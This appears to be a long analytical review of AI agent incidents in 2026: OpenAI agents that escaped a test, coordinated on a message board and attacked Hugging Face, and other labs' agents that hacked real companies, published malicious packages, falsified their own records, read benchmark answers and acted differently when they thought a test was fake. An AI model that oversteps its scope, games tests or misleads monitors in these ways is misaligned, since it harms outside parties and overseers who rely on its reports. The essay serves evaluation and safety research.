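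OpenAI's planned remedy makes sense under the simple model. Catching every cheat and giving it no reward would reduce *c* to zero. On a broken task, *h* is also zero, so training would no longer encourage cheating, but it wouldn't discourage it either. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. These rewards raise *h* above zero, which makes honest conduct the better choice.

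### Model alone or scaffold alone

OpenAI's comparison is evidence against the claim that the model alone explains the harm. If the tendency to attack belonged entirely to the model, a new harness and prompt should have made little difference. The comparison does not affect Jeffrey Ladish's narrower point that the models knowingly broke the rules, because that point concerns only what happened in July.

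It is hard to attribute this conduct to the scaffold alone, because agents were already getting around broken tasks in May, on office and science work, and did so more often as training went on. However, research runs often lack production safeguards, so these settings were more like the July test than a customer's product. The findings show that the model had learned a habit, but they don't establish that it would appear with a production prompt.

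OpenAI says that the two models involved in the July attack, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, were similar in scale, but METR estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. If OpenAI launched equal numbers of each model with equal budgets, the 95% share would be good evidence that training rather than size made the difference. The public reports do not give the launch numbers or the budgets.

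The most likely explanation is that training produced a habit of going around obstacles and the test scaffold did little to restrain it. As with capabilities, whether this counts as an interaction depends on the scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a production prompt cuts every model's rate of attacks a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01% for an older model and from 20% to 0.2% for a newer one. There is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, but the prompt lowers the newer model's rate by almost 19 percentage points more than the older one's. Across 1,000 agents, leaving out the prompt would mean about 10 more attacks with the older model and 198 more with the newer one. A developer that had tested without the prompt for years without trouble could therefore have a serious problem with its next model, even with the same scaffold.

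## Whether many long-running agents can do what one cannot

Unlike an ordinary customer's agent, the July agents could also read one another's messages. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone. The evidence supports this well for experiments in which an agent had to risk or end its own run to learn something. For everything else, it is hard to separate the benefit of working together from the benefit of having hundreds of agents work for days.

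### How the agents organized themselves

The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of July 8 and the end of July 13. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 times. Other agents had started communicating by a different route about five hours earlier, and the agent that founded the main message board did not know about them. The idea of improvising a way to communicate evidently came easily to these models, whose training had sometimes rewarded doing so.

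Some agents managed others. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents that METR examined, 9 had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator, often through other agents. The group also developed rules for shared resources. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask the others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later thanked the teammate.

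The coordinator had taken over much of its work from the agent that founded the board. Both had the same impossible task, but the coordinator had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it notes on what the group had found and what remained to be done. The coordinator skipped a check that the notes described as finished. A project could therefore last longer than one agent's budget allowed.

On July 19, according to OpenAI, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. A test of this second model in a clean environment would have shown only what it could do without that material.

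Agents also took risks for the group. OpenAI had given them widely varying reasoning budgets, and they divided the work partly by budget size. Those with large budgets tended to coordinate. They appointed recruiters, who looked for agents near the end of their budgets and persuaded them to try experiments that could crash their runs or ruin their tasks. One agent hesitated because it still had a very large budget. But it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," since it believed it had already spoiled its chances of passing.

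Others were more careful. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment canceled its own attempt minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its task outweighed what the others would learn. But most agents freely shared what they found. METR saw few explicit trades and noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

### How many were willing to join

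More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack on Hugging Face, though some may have taken part only briefly. Participation on the board was about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could read data from a Hugging Face server, then rose steeply within hours. The timing is consistent both with agents following their peers and with agents responding to an opportunity that now looked real.

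The 90% figure doesn't describe a typical agent in the test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Even if the total was only 20,000, the board's users made up at most 6% and the 700 or so attackers at most 3.5%. The 533 had also spent hours cooperating without authorization before the attack began, so they were probably more willing than average. But most of the remaining agents never found the board and had no chance to refuse. METR's transcripts cover only agents that came into contact with the board, so they can't show what the others would have done.

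### Time and difficulty

OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. This could happen even if an agent's willingness to break rules stayed the same throughout its run. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of finding and joining the board in each hour of work. The chance that it has joined is about 5% after 5 hours and 39% after 50 hours. OpenAI's finding that agents used more methods outside the rules as they went on suggests that their conduct did get worse, but the company has not published rates per hour of work. In either case, short test runs would make the model look safer than it is in long runs.

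Being stuck on a task mattered a great deal too. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those discussed on the board, and the other 700 made up the remaining 7%. Dividing each share by the number of tasks in its group gives

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other. OpenAI rounded the 93%, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 44 to 51. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 213 tasks, no more than 15 of which a model had ever solved.

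The ratio of 47 is better evidence about agents that are stuck than about agents with impossible tasks, because the 198 unsolved tasks may include some that are possible but very hard. Some impossible tasks may also be missing from the 198. If at least 30% of all the tasks are impossible, as the benchmark paper estimates, that makes about 269, so models must have "solved" at least 71 of them by another route.

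It also doesn't separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of the time spent on it. An agent that solves its task stops working, while one that can't may continue until its budget runs out, which gives it many more hours to find the board. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to compare agents that had worked for equally long on solvable and unsolvable tasks. In practice, the problem is a large budget combined with a task the agent can't solve, since a stuck agent with little budget soon stops and an agent with an easy task has no reason to look for help.

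### Sharing discoveries or doing more work

A simple calculation shows how much difference communication can make. Suppose reaching a goal takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making any one of them. Let *p* be that chance and *N* the number of agents. The chances of success are

isolated agents: 1 − (1 − p³)ᴺ

agents that share: (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)³.

An isolated agent has to make all three discoveries itself, so even with 100 agents the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.01%. If the agents share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once, and the chance rises to about 25%. A tester who ran the agents separately would almost certainly miss what they could do as a group.

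But a single agent that made 100 independent attempts at each discovery would also have a 25% chance. In this example, sharing helps a group do better than the same number of isolated agents, but no better than one agent with the whole group's budget.

The lone agent would take far longer, however. If 700 agents worked for the roughly 13 hours it took to gain administrator access at Hugging Face, one agent at the same pace would need more than a year to do as much. Much of their work was duplicated, so this is an upper limit, but Hugging Face shut the agents out on the third day of the attack. Speed can determine whether an intrusion succeeds when the defender will eventually notice it.

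The calculation also assumes that agents try different things, and copies of the same model often don't. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a programming experiment in which 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. If all 100 agents in the example made identical attempts, they would do no better than one.

The attack on Hugging Face partly fits the sharing explanation, although one agent made two of the main discoveries. The agent that founded the board asked for Hugging Face credentials, and a second agent found some. The second agent was also the first to get a Hugging Face server to disclose data. After a third agent repeated that result and posted it, hundreds of agents switched to the attack, and one of those on the board was then the first to run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

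### Testing METR's judgement

METR claims that the group did several things a lone agent likely could not. Agents built easier versions of many of the programs they were supposed to attack, learned something about how OpenAI's scorer ran, developed tools that falsified parts of the agents' own records, and maintained shared access to the internet. METR says it can't tell how hard these were without further experiments, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

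Single agents could manage some of the steps. At least three seem to have falsified part of their own records before another agent did so using the method that later spread through the group. OpenAI reports that two agents independently gained control of the machine surrounding their sandbox on July 9. In May, during training, an agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file it needed. These cases make it less likely that each step required a group, though some of the July agents may have benefited from what others had posted.

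METR's claim is much stronger for experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them, because a lone agent would have learned nothing from them. In one, an agent volunteered for an action that might crash it and promised to report back, but never did. Within about ten minutes, the other agents had concluded that the loss was permanent and warned everybody against repeating the action.

The same applies to the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the group after their own runs had ended. A lone agent could have collected this information, but its run would have ended before it could use it. The group learned only a small part of how OpenAI started the scorer.

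By July 13 the agents had still not found a general way past the scorer, their main goal, even though the check they expected did not exist.

Coordination often failed in smaller ways too. One agent proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, then went ahead when nobody replied. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a request to hold off. One agent used very little data to predict when the next wave of container restarts would come. Others hurried their plans as a result, but no wave came. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, 19 agents began signing messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

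Nobody has run a controlled comparison, such as giving the same agents the same total budget but no way to communicate, or giving one agent the budget of hundreds. The closest thing to a natural experiment came on July 12, when the eleven main coordinators suddenly stopped and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had turned up little that was useful, so the drop doesn't show how much the coordinators had mattered.

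### Other teams of agents

Anthropic came closer to a controlled comparison when it had agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and, for comparison, assigned independent agents to particular parts of the same projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 flaws and the independent ones found 21.

The coordinating agents, however, used about 27 million tokens, against 6.5 million for the independent agents. They also found about three times as many flaws per token, but they could search anywhere, and roughly half of their findings came from places the independent agents had not been told to search. Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient in the core code that both groups searched. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from the extra tokens and the freedom to choose where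 to search. The coordinating agents also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Anthropic still expects coordination and specialization to prove better in future.

Groups did worse than a single agent when the work depended on combining what each member knew. In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all had favored the worse option, and the facts that showed the other was better were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The July agents' belief in a nonexistent check looks like a related failure, because more than a thousand agents can share a mistake as easily as a discovery.

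They can also overwhelm shared resources. When Anthropic had agents compete for limited bandwidth, one group submitted 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. OpenAI's agents had similarly overwhelmed their shared software service in early July.

The most impressive example of a large team comes from mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which dozens of agents wrote in 11 days and which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Two months later, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described how 1,000 agents running an early version of that model reproduced the result. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives their time as 30 hours, which is about nine times as fast.

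The larger team may have done more work in total. If all its agents ran throughout, they worked 30,000 agent-hours, whereas 50 agents running for 11 days would have worked 13,200. The model and tools had also changed, and the first proof was already public, so the speedup can't be credited to the number of agents alone. A formal proof also suits a large team unusually well because it breaks into thousands of pieces that a computer can check individually, so agents don't have to trust each other's work.

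The Fermat agents were also meant to communicate. According to Martin, they used a shared database and worked under layered safety controls. OpenAI had no comparable controls on its agents' messages because it didn't expect them to message each other.

One agent may be enough for many tasks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) says that single agents handle most business workflows well. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can become too capable to gain much from working in groups. Similarly, strong models often gain less from a richer scaffold on routine tasks.

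But stronger models may also collaborate better. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting code changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5, the most recent model in the experiment, both shared code and got most of its changes accepted. All the games were poor, so better coordination did not yet produce a better result.

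Groups can also behave in ways that a test of one agent would never show. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began disabling each other's accounts and shutting down each other's programs.

How the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model ended by force or never settled, while 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. That makes it risky to predict how groups of agents running a new model will behave from tests with an older one, even when the task and tools are the same.

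## Whether the test setup was to blame, and what stricter isolation costs

OpenAI says its agents escaped an isolated test in July through previously unknown software flaws. Agents in other organizations' tests reached real systems in 2026 without escaping. A mistake had left the internet connection open at Irregular, the security testing firm, while testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had opened it on purpose.

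| Tester | Internet access the testers intended | What happened | What the prompt told agents about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly, only a shared service for installing software | Agents got past the barrier through unknown flaws | To use only the specified flaw |
| Irregular | None | A configuration error left the internet open | That they had no internet access |
| AISI | Open access, for downloading tools | Agents used it against real people and organizations | Which networks were in scope, but not how they could use the internet |

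A truly sealed environment would have protected outsiders in all three cases, which is a strong point for Heidy Khlaaf and others who blame the setup. But sealing the AISI test would have removed something the testers wanted, and models given the same open connection did not all behave the same way.

### A barrier missing by mistake

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents involving six runs, all in environments that Irregular had built. Each agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The agents were told in the prompt that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and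 Irregular that neither company had noticed.

In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and accessed a database with several hundred rows of its production data. In July, Anthropic described this as the most serious impact it had found. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it before the registry removed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organizations, and neither had detected anything.

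Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search had missed the transcripts, which staff found while gathering material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Other developers had used Irregular too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that one of its models had exploited a real website whose domain matched a fictional target. Within days, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had done something similar. In a statement carried by The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

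Google was among the last to come forward, Sabin (2026) noted in September in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May, reportedly without retrieving any information. The Wall Street Journal, which Willison quotes, reported that Google had known about the intrusions since July and had not thought they warranted disclosure.

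Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff normally check fictional names against real companies, but missed this one because the real domain was little known. The agents' instructions gave the internal addresses where they should find the target, and nearly all of the agents kept to those addresses. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

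Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario. But Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios, and another challenge for the fourth incident, so the problem with the open connection seems to have extended beyond one unlucky name.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. In July it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On that reading, the failure to isolate the environments was nearly the whole problem.

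### Different conduct behind the same open door

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It now thinks the models showed two faults of their own: biased reasoning, which let them explain away signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Part of the evidence comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from its incident without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized this about 1% of the time.

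Anthropic also reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, after editing what they had just seen. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it said the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and clearer evidence of a real internet raised that share to 88%. It went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the clearer evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

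Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified the company as real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for the company to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model still acted against it in about two thirds of reruns. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

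These reruns began partway through runs that had already gone wrong, which may have made the models more likely to continue. They still make it hard to blame everything on the missing barrier. Anthropic's revised explanation is also more credible because it places more blame on the company's own product than the first did.

Google's models offer a rough comparison. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion after working out that it had entered a real company's systems, whereas Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs. Gemini had already broken in before it stopped, and nobody outside Google appears to have checked Google's account. Irregular argues that the incident reveals little about any particular model because the website lacked common protections and most leading models could have exploited it. This is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped and others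 did not.

The fourth incident does give reason to blame the setup. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, realized it could not finish, and tried to abort the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test harness prevented it from doing so. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other targets and broke into an outside party's machine. A working stop command might have prevented that intrusion even with the internet connection open.

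### Internet access on purpose

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one when its own incident occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could fetch tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters.

On July 28, three days after the agents' misconduct began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped the related tests and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI eventually identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

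In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how agents could and could not use the internet. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions involved real outside accounts and services that it didn't need for the task. In one, it used a credential that another developer's agent had left in public, so one company's agent was building on the misconduct of another's.

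Most of the agents given open internet access and no cyber filters did not attack real targets, though Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that some did. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol only about 2% of the time. Some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent, but the choice of model evidently affected how often agents took unsanctioned actions.

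The task also contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but notes that some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training. Anthropic's reruns suggest that such a rule would have helped, but perhaps not for long. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in its context, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A rule given at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns might therefore have little influence by the end. OpenAI's agents also broke an explicit rule in July.

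AISI says it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. This is the strongest evidence in the case for blaming the combination of model and setup. Access that had seemed acceptable with weaker models became dangerous with a stronger one, and this required no new fault in the setup.

METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to treat any initial scan with caution.

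### Why testers want realism

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks can make agents look better or worse than they are. Scores can be too high because any task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train for. But an agent may also fail because it meets a CAPTCHA or a usage limit, which reveals little about the ability being tested. The paper proposes supplementing benchmarks with a few long, realistic tasks that people examine closely.

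In the first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded, though people intervened five times. Four of the interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault because it had lost track of credentials it already had, but it recovered after asking for help. An automated benchmark might have recorded a failure.

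Realistic tests are expensive. The app cost about $1,000, and an earlier experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler cost about $20,000. Repeating such tests hundreds of times is impractical, so benchmarks tend to use short tasks and small budgets. This is a particular problem when testing for dangerous abilities, because testers want to know the best an agent can do with enough time and help, and the average result from cheap runs may be far below that.

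The App Store test also shows that realism creates hazards even when the task is harmless. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form, and Kapoor and colleagues found out only later, when they read the logs. They had isolated the agent's computer, checked on it daily and kept the final release under human control, which was enough for a breathing-exercise app. Daily checks would be far too infrequent for a hacking test like OpenAI's, in which the attack on Hugging Face escalated within hours.

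The conflict is therefore inherent in dangerous-capability testing. Good tools, long budgets, internet access and disabled safeguards help an agent show what it can do, but they also increase the damage it can do if it strays. Irregular says that without internet access "threat scenarios lose fidelity", because real attackers use the internet.

How much a test loses through isolation depends on the test. ExploitGym gives agents the software they have to attack, so isolating it with a local copy of the tools they need would probably preserve most of its value. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Tasks that require research on the live web are harder to isolate, and a task that consists of using real websites cannot be air-gapped. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorized edits and had tried and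 failed to exploit one of its tools. Willison's best guess is that they were training for research tasks. He also quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department website.

### What a failed test can show

Suppose an agent attempts a task 20 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰, which is about 67% when *p* is 2%. At that same success rate, 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. With 95% confidence, the 20 failures rule out only success rates above about 14%.

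Even that limit applies only to more attempts under the same conditions, not to a better scaffold, a larger budget or tools the sandbox lacked. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting cost alongside results and, where possible, the success rate for a given budget or number of attempts, so that readers can judge whether more effort would have helped.

Barnett and Thiergart think the gap matters most when the concern is a system acting on its own. To assess misuse, testers need to find only what human attackers could get out of a model. But an autonomous system might use abilities that no person had brought out. It might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly. Extra training can counter this for known kinds of task, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can supply training examples of an attack that people have not thought of.

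### How cheating corrupts a score

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, got out of a cybersecurity test without hacking anyone. It found that it could reach the internet, downloaded the benchmark's official files and read the solutions. The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) attributes the disclosure to the tester, Frontier Security, rather than to Moonshot.

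The damage was to the measurement. Let *h* be the share of tasks that a model can solve honestly, and *c* the share of the remaining tasks for which it gets the answer by cheating. Its score is

S = h + (1 − h)c.

A model that solves 40% of the tasks without cheating scores 40%, but a weaker model that solves 20% and cheats on half of the rest scores 60% and ranks higher.

Testers who catch the cheating still can't determine *h*. If they count the affected tasks as failures, the score may be too low, because the model might have solved some of them honestly. If they leave those tasks out, the score may be too high, because models are more likely to cheat on tasks they find difficult. Barnett and Thiergart's rule that success establishes a minimum level of ability holds only if the agent succeeded using the ability the test was meant to measure.

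Cheating on a hacking test can require hacking. GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 ExploitGym flags without using the intended flaws. Those flags may be weak evidence of how well it can exploit the intended flaws, but they show that it could reach protected data another way, and a single number can't represent both abilities.

The people involved disagreed about who was at fault. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* quotes Yaron Singer, Frontier Security's chief executive, who admitted "a leak in the sandbox" but thought Kimi's use of it suggested weaker internal guardrails. AISI blamed the tester's configuration, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Escaped Its Sandbox and Cheated the Benchmark*. Both can be right, because a sealed sandbox would have kept the answers out of reach but would not have changed the model's readiness to look for them.

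Isolation would have made this test more informative as well as safer. Kapoor and colleagues list internet access as a weakness of their own method for a similar reason. With internet access, it is hard to tell whether an agent can do a kind of task or has looked up that particular task, and an agent tested a year later will find more online.

### Agents that know they are in a test

Whether a model knows it is being tested matters less for measuring what it can do than for measuring how it behaves. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that if it could publish an app, it could do so whether or not it knew about the test. But a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently elsewhere. Barnett and Thiergart therefore think that tempting a model to misbehave can reveal a bad tendency but can never show that the model's tendencies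 are good.

In the hacking incidents, however, the belief that nothing was real seems to have made some models behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake.

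The effect on the results is easy to see with a little algebra. Let *q* be the chance that a model takes its surroundings for a simulation, *s* its rate of harmful actions when it does, and *r* its rate when it does not. The rate that testers observe is

T = qs + (1 − q)r.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *q* and *s* are both 90% and *r* is zero. The model then does harm in 81% of test runs. If it mistakes the real world for a simulation 5% of the time in ordinary use, it does harm in 4.5% of real runs, so the test would overstate the danger eighteenfold. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, *s* is below *r* and the test would understate the danger.

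*q* is also not a fixed property of the setting. In the real incidents, the models were told in a prompt that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat real websites as fake. If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased, the model was also more likely to conclude that it was in a simulation when that conclusion allowed it to continue.

This makes it hard to interpret the better results of newer models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. Anthropic has some evidence for the training explanation. When it added more alignment exercises to a model's training, biased reasoning fell on a separate test. But that test was simulated too, and Anthropic is cautious about applying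 its simulated results to the real world.

Differences between models in the same simulation are more trustworthy than the attack rates alone. Anthropic recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of its production models carried it out. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had deliberately trained in flawed environments that rewarded cheating carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The production models' results are weak evidence of how they would behave on real networks. But both kinds of model faced the same artificial situation, so the difference between them is good evidence that training can create a willingness to attack.

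Anthropic admits that it had no warning of misconduct this severe from its pre-release tests. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope. METR's reviewers also doubted the wider evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's own internal report.

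### The price of closing the door

Since the incidents, testers have moved toward isolation by default. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organizations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to do the same, and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that tasks are solvable, state what is out of scope, and monitor agents continuously so that any run that breaks the rules is ended.

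Anthropic recommends that prompts tell agents they should not access the internet, instead of telling them that they can't. If the isolation fails, the instruction still applies, but an agent that was told it had no access may conclude that whatever it reaches must be part of the exercise.

Much of the burden of these measures is the time they take. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its pre-release models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk training for several weeks. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations before a release, which leaves little time for careful checks. Morris reports in *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* that researchers say the methods for securing tests are largely understood but that cost and competition discourage their use. If so, deadlines account for some of the apparent conflict between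 safety and good measurement.

Trial runs help, but they will miss rare problems. If agents stray in 1 run out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of showing it.

Automatic stopping rules can also end legitimate runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate actions and ended the run at the first flag, a run of 300 legitimate actions would have only a 5% chance of finishing (0.99³⁰⁰), so the result would depend more on the monitor than on the agent. The problem is especially bad in hacking tests, where legitimate actions look like attacks. Anthropic found that its product filters would have flagged more than 40% of the actions in each of the three transcripts it tested, including many from before the agent had reached the internet.

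A sealed test is easier to monitor, because any contact with an outside system is a reason to stop. When testers allow internet access, a monitor has to judge what each contact is for, and the agent's explanations can mislead it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims to be in a simulation, and about 50% when it couldn't see the model's reasoning. Anthropic reports that its newer blocking monitors reliably catch the behavior in these incidents, though it built them after learning about the first three.

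Isolating a test environment can also make the test less useful for studying how a model behaves. The more artificial the environment, the easier it is for the model to infer, correctly, that its actions will have no real consequences.

A sensible compromise would be to seal the tests that run thousands of times without close attention, and to allow real internet access only in a few runs that people watch from start to finish. The sealed runs would give most of the information about ability, and the open runs would show behavior that doesn't appear in the sandbox. But 50 watched runs would have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing something that happens once in 10,000 runs, so the rarest misconduct on the open internet would probably go unseen until many more agents had internet access.

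## Whether being unreleased adds to the danger

OpenAI changed its description of the model behind most of the July attack within a week. On July 21 it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model" had broken into Hugging Face. The word "pre-release" suggested a product that would soon reach customers. On July 28 OpenAI added that the model was an internal research prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part. OpenAI's August technical report described the prototype as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other abilities. Only a few staff had used it.

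The July wording suggests that the danger came from abilities the public hadn't seen yet, while the August wording suggests it came from what OpenAI had trained the model to do. These explanations are compatible, because two models of the same size can differ in ability. OpenAI never withdrew the phrase "even more capable", but it has not published scores comparing the two models.

A model that is never released can still influence products. The internal research model was one of several that OpenAI trained in May and June. OpenAI had already derived other models from it, and stopped training them on July 25. METR did not examine whether the model would have contributed to products indirectly, for example by generating training data. The other unreleased model, which regained administrator access inside OpenAI on July 19, came from the same family as Astra, the product OpenAI was then preparing.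 It differed from Astra in its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behavior.

### Shares of the attackers and rates of attack

METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI searched its records for agents that had used the message board, it found 1,074 transcripts (about 90%) from the research model and 122 (about 10%) from GPT-5.6 Sol.

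Without the number of runs launched with each model, which OpenAI has not published, these shares don't tell us how likely each was to attack. Suppose there were 20,000 runs, all with these two models, and that 665 of the 700 attackers ran the research model and 35 ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack rates then depend entirely on how OpenAI divided the runs:

| Research model runs | GPT-5.6 Sol runs | Research model attack rate | GPT-5.6 Sol attack rate | Ratio |
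|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | 1,000 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 6.7% | 0.35% | 19 |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 13.3% | 0.23% | 57 |

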